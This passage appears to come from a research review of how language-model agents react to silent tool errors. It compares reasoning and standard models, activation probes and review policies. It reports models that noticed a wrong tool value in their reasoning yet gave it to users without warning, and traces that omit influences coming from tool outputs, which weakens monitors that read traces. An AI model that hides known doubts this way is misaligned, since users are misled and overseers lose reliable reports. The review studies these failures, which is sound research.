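Each of the nine models ran with both a standard prompt and the one that warned of tool failures. The table shows how often three of them completed a task after a tool returned one wrong output.

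| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9.50% | 9.25% |

The warning made a difference of 36.5 points for Gemini but almost none for MiniMax. In the Qwen3 pairs, thinking never lowered a tool's overall adoption rate by more than about 19 points. A comparison of thinking and standard models could therefore come out differently under another prompt, especially if one model in the pair responds more strongly to warnings.

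Both ToolMaze prompts also contain the instruction "Never substitute a tool result with internal knowledge", so an agent that knows the right answer isn't allowed to use it and has to call the tool again, find another tool or stop. This removes much of the potential benefit of thinking. In their arithmetic test, Yang and colleagues told agents to use the code executor, but an agent that distrusted the output could still give its own answer. Kraishan told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have encouraged them to move on instead of reporting a problem.

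How long a fault lasts also matters. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from about 28% of silent faults that affected one call and about 18% of those that affected every call. A second call was enough to correct the value in Kraishan's experiment but not in the arithmetic test, so an agent that could do the calculation itself had a much greater advantage in the arithmetic test.

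## Doubts that appear in the reasoning and not in the answer

A doubt in a reasoning trace helps the user only if the agent acts on it or reports it. If an agent works out that 17 × 23 is 391 but gives the calculator's answer of 351 without mentioning the discrepancy, the user is no better off than if the agent had copied the number without checking it.

Yang and colleagues looked for doubts that the two Qwen3 thinking models expressed in their reasoning traces but left out of their answers. In runs where a model adopted a wrong result from the code executor, one model mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the other 96.0%. Their traces stated the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively, but the models still gave the user the wrong one.

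On the search questions, only about half of the traces in which the model adopted the search result mentioned a conflict. A likely reason is that the models knew fewer of the answers. Without a tool, they solved around 90% of the arithmetic problems but answered only 57.2% and 44.1% of the search questions. A model with no answer of its own may see no conflict with the search result.

In the running example, such a failure might look like this. The model adds 340 and 51 in its trace and gets 391, but the executor returns 351. The model notes the difference, repeats its sum and reruns the code, and gets the same two results. It decides that the executor is more reliable than its mental arithmetic and answers 351. The model's reason for choosing 351 is a guess here, because the counts cover what the models mentioned, but not why a model dropped its own answer or how often it did so by explaining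 the fault away.

When these two models passed on a wrong arithmetic value, they had usually noticed the error but chose to pass it on anyway. At least for arithmetic, the figures suggest that failing to notice wrong values is not the main reason reasoning models pass them on.

### A count of failures only

The percentages come only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they don't show how often a doubt leads to one. Qwen3-235B with thinking adopted 19.2% of the smaller code errors and avoided the rest. If it mentioned a conflict in every run where it avoided the error, fewer than one in five doubts ended in adoption. If it mentioned a conflict in only half of those runs, about three in ten did. Doubt would be a useful safeguard in either case, and the percentages for the failed runs would be the same.

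Counts like these also depend on access to the full trace, and some developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning. If a summary mentions a conflict, the model probably noticed one, but a summary that mentions none may have left out a brief remark. Rates based on summaries are therefore likely to be too low, by an unknown amount, and a comparison between a model with summaries and one with full traces could reflect differences in summarizing more than differences between the models.

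Even a full trace can lack any sign of doubt when the model has rejected the tool's value. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines automatic detectors on arithmetic word problems with a calculator that is sometimes wrong. In one example, the calculator returns 29 where the correct value is 30. The model carries on with 30, without calling the calculator again or noting the error. A detector that looks for reuse of the wrong value correctly finds none. A detector that looks for checking also finds none, so anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that the model had been careless.

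### Warnings in the final answer

Across search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong value included a warning to the user. The rate was 5.3% in search and 1.8% in code, even though code was the tool where the Qwen3 thinking models mentioned conflicts most often.

The search judge counted an answer as a warning if it described the search results, or the value in them, as wrong, inconsistent, poorly sourced, unverified or in conflict with what the model believed. The phrases "according to the search results", "approximately" and "as of the latest data" did not count. That seems right, because agents also use such phrases about correct results, so a user could not take them as a sign of trouble.

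In both settings, Muse-Glimmer-30B warned in about half of its answers that adopted a wrong result. No other model did so in more than one in ten, and many never did. A rough calculation from the numbers of runs suggests that Muse wrote around two-thirds of all the warnings and that the other 13 models warned in only 1% to 2% of their answers that adopted a wrong result. Muse also adopted very few wrong code results, so a model that readily warns can evidently also readily reject wrong results.

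Warnings were even rarer in the document summaries. Muse warned in 2.35% of the summaries that contained a planted claim, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 0.08%, and the other 12 models in none. Those 12 include both Qwen3 pairs, so thinking made no difference to the warning rate in either pair. The agents had never seen the source documents, which was a reason to tell the user that nobody had checked the summaries. Such a statement would have counted as a warning.

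### What the prompts asked for

The agents' silence about their doubts is harder to excuse because they weren't told to report whatever the tool returned. The search prompt only mentioned that a search tool was available. The code prompt told the agent to use the executor "to solve the problem" and to finish with a line containing its final answer as a number. The agent couldn't express a doubt in that line, but it could write anything above it.

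A model might still take "use the tool" to mean that the user wants the tool's number. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of wrong content from a tool, in the user's message, or as background text of the sort a retrieval system adds to a prompt. The table shows average adoption rates in percent.

| Wrong content | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
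|---|---|---|---|
| Number from code | 39.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Document summaries | 39.3 | 36.9 | 37.3 |

The models almost always rejected a wrong number from the user, so they could tell it was wrong and were willing to say so. When the code executor returned the same number, they accepted it in two runs out of five. The instruction to use the tool may explain part of this gap. The rest is presumably because models trust code output more, which is normally justified. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference to how often the models accepted them.

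Yang and colleagues also instructed the six models to disclose inconsistencies in important evidence by stating the competing claims and the basis for each in the visible answer, and saying which one they had used and why. Average adoption fell only slightly, from 75.4% to 72.0% in search, from 39.0% to 38.0% in summaries and from 40.2% to 38.6% in code. Individual models' rates changed much more, and in both directions. In the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 54.9% to 37.5%, and Muse's rose from 49.9% to 61.5%.

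However, adoption is a poor measure of whether this instruction works, because an agent that answers 351 and adds that its own calculation gave 391 has followed the instruction but still counts as having adopted the wrong value. Qwen3-30B was also one of the six models only with its thinking turned off. The results therefore can't show whether an explicit request would bring the thinking models' doubts into their answers.

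### Extra calls

An agent's tool calls can show that it is reacting to a fault even when its reasoning is hidden. Yang and colleagues divided the average number of calls in runs where the tool returned wrong results by the average in runs where it returned correct ones. An agent that makes 6 calls per run when the tool is faulty and 1.5 when it works has a ratio of 4.

With the code executor, nearly every model made more calls when the results were wrong, and several made around ten times as many. The increase was smaller with search. In the summary task, the number of calls hardly changed, with ratios between 0.97 and 1.02. The sub-agent always returned the same text, so asking it again would not have helped, but the agents could not have known that without trying.

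The extra calls suggest that models often doubted the executor's output, including models that went on to adopt it, but they don't show what the models thought was wrong. If a model suspected its own code and rewrote it, the executor's fixed error factor could have misled it. With a factor of 1.1, a program that multiplies 17 by 23 prints 430.1 instead of 391, and so does a program that adds up seventeen 23s. Such agreement between two methods would be good evidence against an ordinary bug, so an agent could finish its checks more confident in the wrong value than when it started.

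DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the experiment's limit of 50 tool calls in 19 runs where the tool returned wrong results. The software then took the tool away and asked for a final answer. The amount by which these runs raised the model's adoption rates suggests that it gave the wrong value in about nine of them. An agent that has called a tool 50 times on one sum has plainly noticed something odd, and a user would want to know about it.

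### A signal inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the fault in the models' internal activations. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations from one layer, to predict whether the executor's result was correct or wrong. They tested it only on runs where the model accepted the result, so the probe could not infer the answer from the model's eventual choice.

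The standard score for such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen run with a wrong result a higher score than a randomly chosen run with a correct result. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Model | Runs with correct results | Runs with wrong results | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 300 | 711 | 0.997 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 300 | 236 | 1.000 |
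| GPT-OSS-20B | 248 | 736 | 0.993 |

The researchers recorded the activations after the tool's first output and before the model wrote anything in response. The activations therefore contained information that separates wrong results from correct ones before any reasoning about the output, even in a model that doesn't think at length. The researchers also tested each probe on problems it had not seen in training, so it could not simply have memorized the answers.

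A probe's success doesn't show that the models detected the wrong results, because a probe can use any feature that differs between the two groups. For example, multiplying a short decimal by an arbitrary factor tends to produce more digits, and if the executor printed them, a probe could succeed by detecting the extra digits. The model also may not use the information that a probe can read.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by changing the model's activations. They first calculated the average difference between the activations after wrong and after correct results on 200 problems. They then added α times this difference to the activations while the model worked on 100 other problems. A positive α pushes the model towards the state it is in after a wrong result, and a negative α pushes it the other way. The table shows the results with a faulty executor. Each cell gives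 the percentage of problems on which the model adopted the wrong value, followed by the percentage it answered correctly.

| Model | α = −0.25 | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 86 / 3 | 58 / 23 | 45 / 29 | 40 / 18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27 / 26 | 28 / 17 | 25 / 7 | 29 / 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46 / 31 | 46 / 28 | 42 / 29 | 39 / 28 |

Qwen3-30B behaved roughly as one would expect if the signal were a kind of doubt. Weakening the signal raised adoption from 58% to 86%, while strengthening it a little lowered adoption and slightly improved accuracy. But when it was strengthened further, to α = 1, the model solved only 10% of the problems even when the executor was working.

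The other two models behaved differently. Strengthening the signal made Gemma less accurate and didn't clearly reduce how often it adopted wrong values, while weakening the signal made it more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B adopted somewhat fewer wrong values with a stronger signal, but it gave no more right answers because more of its runs ended without a usable answer. With 100 problems per cell, differences of a few points are weak evidence. Still, these models don't seem to have a general "this is wrong" signal that a developer could simply turn up.

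### Standard models are silent too

Standard models don't mention conflicts either, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the missing warnings, though a model that has settled a conflict in its trace may be less likely to raise it again. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight, non-reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 542 factual questions without a tool, then got the same questions with a tool result that was correct, wrong or an error message.

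The four instruction-tuned models kept a correct answer after a wrong tool result in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. Two people then read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found none that explicitly acknowledged the disagreement. If the true rate of acknowledgement were 3%, a sample of 120 would contain none only about 2.5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

The prompt asked for the answer in the form "FINAL: <answer>", which may partly explain why the answers left out doubts that appeared in the reasoning. An earlier round of the study, with different questions and marking rules, found acknowledgements in 11 of 118 responses. The models acknowledged explicit errors far more often. After an error message that the service was unavailable, the instruction-tuned models declined to answer in 73.9% to 99.5% of cases.

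These models write no reasoning trace, so when they don't mention the conflict, it's unclear whether they detected it. A separate probe suggests that models sometimes do. In two of four model families, the correct answer still ranked near the top in the model's internal representation while the model repeated the wrong one.

Varlamov and colleagues also checked whether people want disclosure by having two annotators choose the best response in 100 conflict scenarios. The annotators generally preferred the assistant to point out the disagreement. But when a prompt encouraged this by allowing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to withhold an answer and report the disagreement, the rate at which the model followed correct tool results fell from 88% to 24%. A model that reacts this way to a request for candour would be of little use as an agent, though a larger reasoning model might handle the request better.

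### Influences that the trace leaves out

Counting doubts in reasoning traces assumes that a model writes down what affects its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, found that models do this less reliably when the influence comes from a tool. They tested 15 open-weight reasoning models by planting information about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also learns which political side the user favours.

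The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some versions stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The main measure was the share of preference-following answers for which the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Call this V, and let C be the share of all answers that follow the preference. The share that follow it without any such record is then

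C(1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the preference, then 20% of all answers follow it silently when V is 0.6, and 40% do when V is 0.2.

V was lower for tool outputs than for user messages in all 15 models, whether or not the text stated the preference. The gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. V was also lower when the model had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. The exact levels are uncertain because a language model judged the traces and a second judge gave higher values for every model. The main pattern held with both judges.

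Higher reasoning effort raised V in every condition for the two GPT-OSS models, but V remained lower for tool outputs than for user messages. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling did not improve as consistently. Their results are a weaker test, because the experiment compared only "high" with "max" for DeepSeek and 0.70 with 0.99 on Inkling's scale, whereas GPT-OSS ran at low, medium and high. Instructions helped even less reliably than added reasoning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool outputs by at most 0.07. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in some of them this was partly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message.

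The study's tools revealed user preferences rather than returning false values, so it provides limited evidence about silent faults. A model that learns the user's politics from a tool has no answer of its own to compare with the result, so it has no reason to doubt it. By contrast, a wrong multiplication result conflicts with the model's own calculation, which may be why the Qwen3 traces mentioned a conflict so often. If the same tendency extends to wrong values, the trace counts miss some of the tools' influence, most likely in tasks such as search, where the model often has no firm answer of its own.

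The finding matters to developers who have a second model read an agent's traces to look for problems. Gema and colleagues asked two models to detect when an answer had followed a preference, with and without access to the trace. GPT-4o-mini did better with the trace regardless of where the preference had appeared. The trace detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference had appeared in the user's message, not when it had come from a tool.

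## Better judgement or only more suspicion

When thinking makes a model adopt fewer wrong values, as it did for the Qwen3 models, the model may have become better at telling wrong values from right ones, or it may just be rejecting more tool results, right or wrong. To tell which, a researcher also needs to know how often the model rejects correct results.

False alarms matter because most tool results are correct. According to Kraishan, agents report a problem with 58.8% of silent faults and 26.8% of correct results. If those rates hold and one result in 100 is wrong, then out of 1,000 results an agent would question about six of the ten wrong ones and about 265 of the 990 correct ones.

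### Separating judgement from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use in memory and perception tests, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "yes". Applied to tools, it assumes that every result raises some suspicion, and that the agent reports a problem when the suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty results raise more suspicion on average, but the distributions for faulty and correct results overlap. The simplest version of the theory, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies to a memory test, assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same spread.

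The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use these formulas to study when language models choose to act:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the hit rate (the share of faults the agent reports) and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value c describes the threshold and is positive for an agent that is reluctant to report problems.

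For silent faults, Kraishan's pooled rates give a d′ of z(0.588) − z(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84. For loud faults, the hit rate is 91.3%, so d′ is 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98. Under the model's assumptions, an agent shown one correct and one faulty result would find the faulty one more suspicious 72% of the time if the fault was silent and 92% of the time if it was loud, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table compares the pooled rates for silent faults with two invented agents that both detect more.

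| Agent | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan's pooled rates | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.84 |
| More suspicious | 70.0% | 37.6% | 0.84 |
| Better judgement | 70.0% | 26.8% | 1.14 |

If a study published only hit rates, readers could not tell the two invented agents apart. In the example with 1,000 results, the more suspicious agent catches about one more fault than the pooled rates imply but raises about 107 more false alarms.

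### How far to trust these figures

If the errors in the two rates are independent, Kraishan's published intervals give a d′ of roughly 0.4 to 1.3 for silent faults and 1.6 to 2.3 for loud ones. The equal-spread assumption is also doubtful for loud faults, because an error message is either present or absent. The d′ of 1.98 for loud faults is therefore best read as a summary of the two rates.

Pooling six models probably makes d′ too low. Suppose one agent detects 50% of faults with 2.3% false alarms, and another detects 97.7% with 50% false alarms. Each has a d′ of 2, but their average rates, 73.9% and 26.1%, give a d′ of only 1.28.

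The false alarms also come from slightly different situations than the silent faults. In fault-free runs, the judge looked at a call from the middle of the run, while silent faults typically occurred at the second step. Kraishan left out fault-free runs in which that call returned a genuine error, because reporting that error was correct.

An agent can also catch a wrong output by accident. For example, it might reject 351 as the product of 17 and 23 because it thinks 351 is too large, when the correct answer is 391. *Beyond Accuracy*, in which language models review recommendations, therefore records whether a rejection names the actual error. Kraishan's measure does not include this check.

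### The missing false alarm rates

To find out whether reasoning improves judgement, researchers need to measure how often a reasoning model and its matched standard model catch wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones. Kraishan, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tested matched pairs, but none published both rates for each model. The 2024 calculator study comes closest because it mixed correct and wrong outputs. Most errors under chain of thought in that study were false rejections, but it compared prompts rather than reasoning models with standard ones.

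The missing false alarm rates could change the interpretation of Kraishan's main comparison. Across all four faults, the standard Qwen model detected 84.0% and its reasoning counterpart 67.5%. If the standard model's false alarm rate was the pooled 26.8% and the reasoning model's was about 12%, the two have the same d′, meaning the reasoning model was equally good at spotting faults but reported them less readily. For the Claude pair, the equivalent rate for the reasoning model is about 19%. Anyone should be able to calculate the real rates from Kraishan's released data, but each Qwen model had only 48 fault-free runs, so even a gap between 27% and 12% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

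Closely related models can differ in how readily they say yes. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Of two Mistral-Small-24B releases of the same size, one was too reluctant to say yes and the other too ready. The researchers also made copies of four models with altered activations and trained the originals to imitate them. This moved the originals' threshold for saying yes but did not significantly change their sensitivity. Further training can therefore change a model's readiness to act without improving its judgement. However, nearly all the models ran with reasoning off, and none had to judge a tool's output.

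Yang and colleagues reported accuracy when the tool's result was correct for six models in their main tests, but not for either Qwen3 thinking model. In arithmetic, accuracy would be a poor substitute for a false alarm rate anyway, because a model that distrusts a correct 391 and then calculates 391 itself is still scored as correct.

Search is more revealing because the models often don't know the answer. Yang and colleagues tested an instruction to compare search results with prior knowledge before answering. With the instruction, Qwen3-30B with thinking off adopted slightly fewer plausible wrong answers (77.9%, down from 81.9%), but its accuracy when the results were correct fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Muse-Glimmer-30B's adoption of wrong answers fell from 67.7% to 60.1%, and its accuracy with correct results rose slightly, from 97.4% to 98.1%. The instruction seems to have made Muse-Glimmer-30B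 more careful and Qwen3-30B mostly worse at using search.

Part of Qwen's loss may come from skipping searches, which left it with no result to judge. It received the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions with the instruction, compared with an average of about 378 without it.

### Overruling a correct calculation

Reasoning models sometimes reject correct results. *When to Trust Tools?* studies open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, such as ReTool-32B and SimpleTIR-7B, trained with reinforcement learning to write and run Python while reasoning about mathematics. In an audit of more than 32,000 cases, a language model read each answer alongside a reference solution and recorded whether the reasoning contradicted the code's output and, if so, which of the two the audited model followed.

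Among the wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained such a conflict, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of the conflicts. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by reasoning.

These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show that the models usually trust themselves over the tool. Suppose a model's reasoning conflicts with the tool's output 100 times, and the tool is right in 80 cases and the model's reasoning in the other 20. If the model follows the tool in 70 of the 80 and its own reasoning in 14 of the 20, it trusts itself in only 24 of the 100 conflicts. But 16 of its answers are wrong, and it trusted itself in 10 of those. Someone who checked only the wrong answers would put the rate of self-trust at 63% instead of 24%.

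The study found that models ignored a correct tool in at least 15% of errors, but that count includes wrong answers in which the model accepted the code's output and then misread it. This is because the prompt used for the count covered only whether the output was correct. The study also didn't include standard models for comparison, so it can't show that reasoning training made models more likely to ignore a correct tool.

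Its remedy shows how the right amount of trust depends on the kind of fault. The Python executor worked throughout, so a wrong output normally meant the model had written the wrong code. The researchers measured the model's confidence in each piece of code by averaging the probabilities of the code's tokens. If confidence was above a fixed level, they inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the output, and if it was below, they inserted one telling it to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

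The same remedy could do harm if the executor is broken. A model can write the code for 17 × 23 with near certainty, so the inserted sentence would tell it to believe the executor's output of 351, even though the correct answer is 391.

### Giving up a right answer

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite error, where a model abandons a correct answer after using a tool. To track such changes, they had the model choose an option before and after each tool call, without further reasoning, and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

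In 84,347 such comparisons with Qwen3-Coder-30B, tool calls raised the probability of the right answer by 17.2 points on average. When the model had already assigned the right answer a probability of at least 80%, tool calls lowered it by 15.5 points.

Some decline is expected, since a probability near 100% has little room to rise. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the observed changes among questions of similar difficulty. In the shuffled data, 10.3% of these confident right answers fell below 50%, compared with 16.3% in the real data. In the example about choosing 82 items from 85, the model ended up giving the wrong option a probability of 99%.

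The models rarely looked unsure, even when the evidence contradicted their answers. GPT-5 labelled 1,964 wrong answers as contradicted by the tool's evidence, and in 99.0% of these cases the model that had answered still gave its answer a probability of at least 80%. That figure probably overstates the models' conviction, because a model that has just written "D" and must immediately choose a letter will almost always choose D again. Human auditors classed only 45.4% of 240 wrong traces as confidently wrong. The 99.0% figure also describes confidence at the end of a run, so it does not show how much the evidence had lowered that confidence.

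Confidence does say something about which answer to keep. Zhao and colleagues ran each question once with tools and once without. When the answers differed, a program kept the one in which the model was more certain. Treating a correctly kept no-tool answer as a hit, and a wrongly kept one as a false alarm, gives a d′ for each model:

| Model | Kept the no-tool answer when it was right | Kept it when the tool-assisted answer was right | d′ |
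|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 81.3% | 48.9% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 71.2% | 29.5% | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.4% | 42.6% | 0.45 |

The program protected more right answers for Qwen3-Coder than for any other model, but it made its best choices for Nemotron. Qwen3-Coder leads in the first column because of a general preference for the no-tool answer.

### Is the extra doubt well aimed?

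So models can err by trusting their own answers too much or too little. If reasoning only made a model trust its own answers more, it would prevent some errors and cause others. Neither study compares reasoning with no reasoning, so neither shows whether reasoning makes a model trust itself more or less.

The Qwen3 search tests by Yang and colleagues offer an indirect clue. If thinking had only lowered the threshold for doubt, z of the rejection rate should rise by the same amount on every type of question under the equal-spread model. The table shows the share of plausible wrong answers that the models avoided without and with thinking, calculated from the adoption rates.

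| Model | Type of fact | Avoided the wrong answer | Rise in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Never changes | 29.3% → 58.2% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | Changes fast | 17.9% → 30.2% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Never changes | 22.5% → 54.8% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B | Changes fast | 17.2% → 23.2% | 0.21 |

In both models, the rise is larger for facts that never change, where memory is most reliable. That looks more like better judgement than general suspicion. However, the models might also have become more likely to keep any answer they treated as settled, even when it was wrong. Running both versions of each model on the same questions with correct search results would show whether that happened.

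In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed more tasks with thinking when the tools worked correctly, which is somewhat reassuring. If thinking made these models doubt more correct results, they lost fewer tasks to those doubts than they gained from thinking in other ways.

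## Being able to check a result and actually checking it

An agent may pass on a wrong value because it can't tell that the value is wrong, or because it never reasons about whether the tool's output is right. A more capable model would help with the first problem, but the second requires something that makes the agent check.

Lack of ability does not seem to be the main obstacle to catching wrong tool outputs, at least in arithmetic. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that six models adopted wrong numbers from a code executor in about 40% of runs but almost always rejected wrong numbers from the user. On problems the models could solve without a tool, the adoption rates were 39.4% for the executor's numbers and 0.2% for the user's.

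The models took the user's numbers into account. They answered about 97% of the problems correctly when the user supplied the correct number, compared with about 86% when they had neither a number nor a tool. They seem to have used correct numbers and rejected wrong ones, which is how an agent should treat a calculator's output.

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the interaction. The prompts differed too, since the executor prompt told the agent to use the tool, while the no-tool prompt told the model to solve the problem itself. In the search version of this experiment, the runs with user-supplied text used the no-tool prompt. If the arithmetic version did the same, the model was told to do the calculation that exposes the error. The gap therefore shows that these models could catch the errors when the situation led them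 to do the calculation, but it doesn't measure trust in tools alone.

### Tool-Induced Myopia

Having a tool may lead a model to narrow its reasoning to what the tool can compute, which *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls Tool-Induced Myopia. For example, a model asked for the smallest possible value of an expression may try many cases in Python and report the lowest result without proving that no lower value exists.

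In one study, seven models attempted 1,000 competition problems, with and without Python. Code helps with these problems but is not enough to solve them. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among correct answers, however, the models left out 48.8% of the reference solution's steps with Python, compared with 46.2% without it, and the judge, GPT-5, preferred the solutions written without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. These average effects are small and vary by model. For example, the judge preferred the solutions Claude Opus 4 wrote with Python. Most models reasoned worse as they made more tool calls.

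Thinking models used Python on about 50% more problems than the other models, so extended reasoning did not stop them from relying on it. Python worked correctly throughout, so we can't tell from this study how the models would have treated a wrong output. But an agent that has its tool do the derivation has less work of its own to check a wrong result against.

To make GPT-4.1 rely less on the tool, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told it to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to those of the ordinary Python version in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% the model had reached with no tool.

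### A compulsory second look

In their experiment with 31 mathematics problems, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also varied how the agent could check its work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved the same problems under each policy, with and without a wrong tool result. Every prompt told the agent to use tools "rather than doing arithmetic or algebra by hand", which discourages the most obvious check. The four policies were:

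- **No review.** The agent's first answer is final.
- **Compulsory second look.** The software holds back the first answer and asks the agent to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, then submit again.
- **Optional reviewer.** The agent may send a result to a fresh copy of the model, which sees only the problem and the claimed result.
- **Optional verification tool.** The agent may call a tool that tests a result by a different operation, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

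With working tools, accuracy was above 96% under every policy. The table shows accuracy in the runs with a wrong result.

| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 72.4% (21/29) | 81.5% (22/27) |
| Compulsory second look | 100% (28/28) | 100% (27/27) |
| Optional reviewer | 79.3% (23/29) | 80.0% (20/25) |
| Optional verification tool | 79.3% (23/29) | 84.6% (22/26) |

On the problems that allow a direct comparison, the second look corrected eight of Haiku's wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, which would rarely happen by chance (p = .008). Sonnet had only five wrong answers to correct, and its improvement is less certain (p = .06). Each model wrongly flagged a correct tool result in only one of 31 runs, and accuracy with working tools did not fall.

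In one of the corrected runs, Sonnet had to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and the tool returned 88/5. Sonnet calculated that 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, flagged the tool's result, repeated the call and got 16.

### How often agents check and how often checks succeed

To compare the policies, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi split the success rate into parts. Let S be a right final answer. Let C be a check, meaning that the agent repeats the computation, tests the result another way or calls a verifier. Then

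Pr(S) = Pr(C) · Pr(S | C) + Pr(not C) · Pr(S | not C).

The first product is the share of runs in which the agent checked and got the answer right. The second is the share in which it got the answer right without checking. These are the figures for both models together:

| Policy | Runs with a check | Right after a check | Right without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory second look | 90.9% (50/55) | 50/50 | 5/5 |
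| Optional reviewer | 68.5% (37/54) | 37/37 | 6/17 |
| Optional verification tool | 74.5% (41/55) | 39/41 | 6/14 |

For the optional reviewer, the formula gives 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353 ≈ 0.80. Checks almost always succeeded under all three policies, so the policies differed mainly in how often agents checked. If agents with the optional reviewer had checked in 90.9% of runs and the other two rates had stayed the same, they would have succeeded about 94% of the time.

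But the other rates might not have stayed the same. Agents may check mainly when an error is easy to see, in which case the extra checks would fail more often. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi therefore treat the link between checking and success as a correlation. The figures are also limited evidence about the verifiers, because agents did most of the checks themselves and called the reviewer in only seven of 54 runs and the verification tool in 19 of 55.

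The perfect scores also come from favourable conditions and small samples. The problems were easy enough to solve mentally, and the fault affected only one call. In 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory second look, the agent just repeated the same call and received the right value, so part of the gain may come from retrying. No cell of the accuracy table has more than 29 runs, and even 28 correct answers out of 28 are compatible with a true rate as low as 88%.

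### Checking or just trying again?

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports an experiment that distinguishes checking a result from retrying the call. Agents answered questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. The software corrupted the first relevant tool result, for example by attaching the top revenue to the wrong store, but it left the table intact, and later calls returned correct data.

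Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89% of 118 tasks in a single attempt. When the software ran each task a second time from scratch and kept the second answer, the rate rose to 100%, although the prompt didn't mention checking. When the software instead gave the model its first answer and told it to verify that answer, the rate was 90%, or 97% with an added checklist of things to look for.

The retry's higher score does not show that verification is worse, because at least some of the lead is a scoring error. On a subset of 20 tasks, human graders accepted every answer from the verification runs, while the automatic scorer had accepted 80%. But the instruction to verify brought no clear benefit beyond a second look at the data.

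In a smaller test, Tao and Yin controlled what that second look would find. With correct data, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer. With fully corrupted data, no retry or review did. The questions in this test depended on the tables, so the agents could not work out the answers themselves, as they could with 17 × 23. A compulsory review can't be expected to correct an agent's answer when the agent has no access to better evidence.

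### Asking for a check in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but Kraishan found that this made no measurable difference. One added line told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Detection of all faults rose by 0.6 points for the standard model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both well within chance, and false alarms did not change.

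This conflicts with the 2024 calculator study, where a short disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 30 points or more. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the earlier models judged a single output on request, while these agents had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer plan. The agents may also have had no firm expectation to check against, because most of the values came from a simulated environment. Kraishan tested one sentence and one model family, and doesn't report how often the agents carried out the check.

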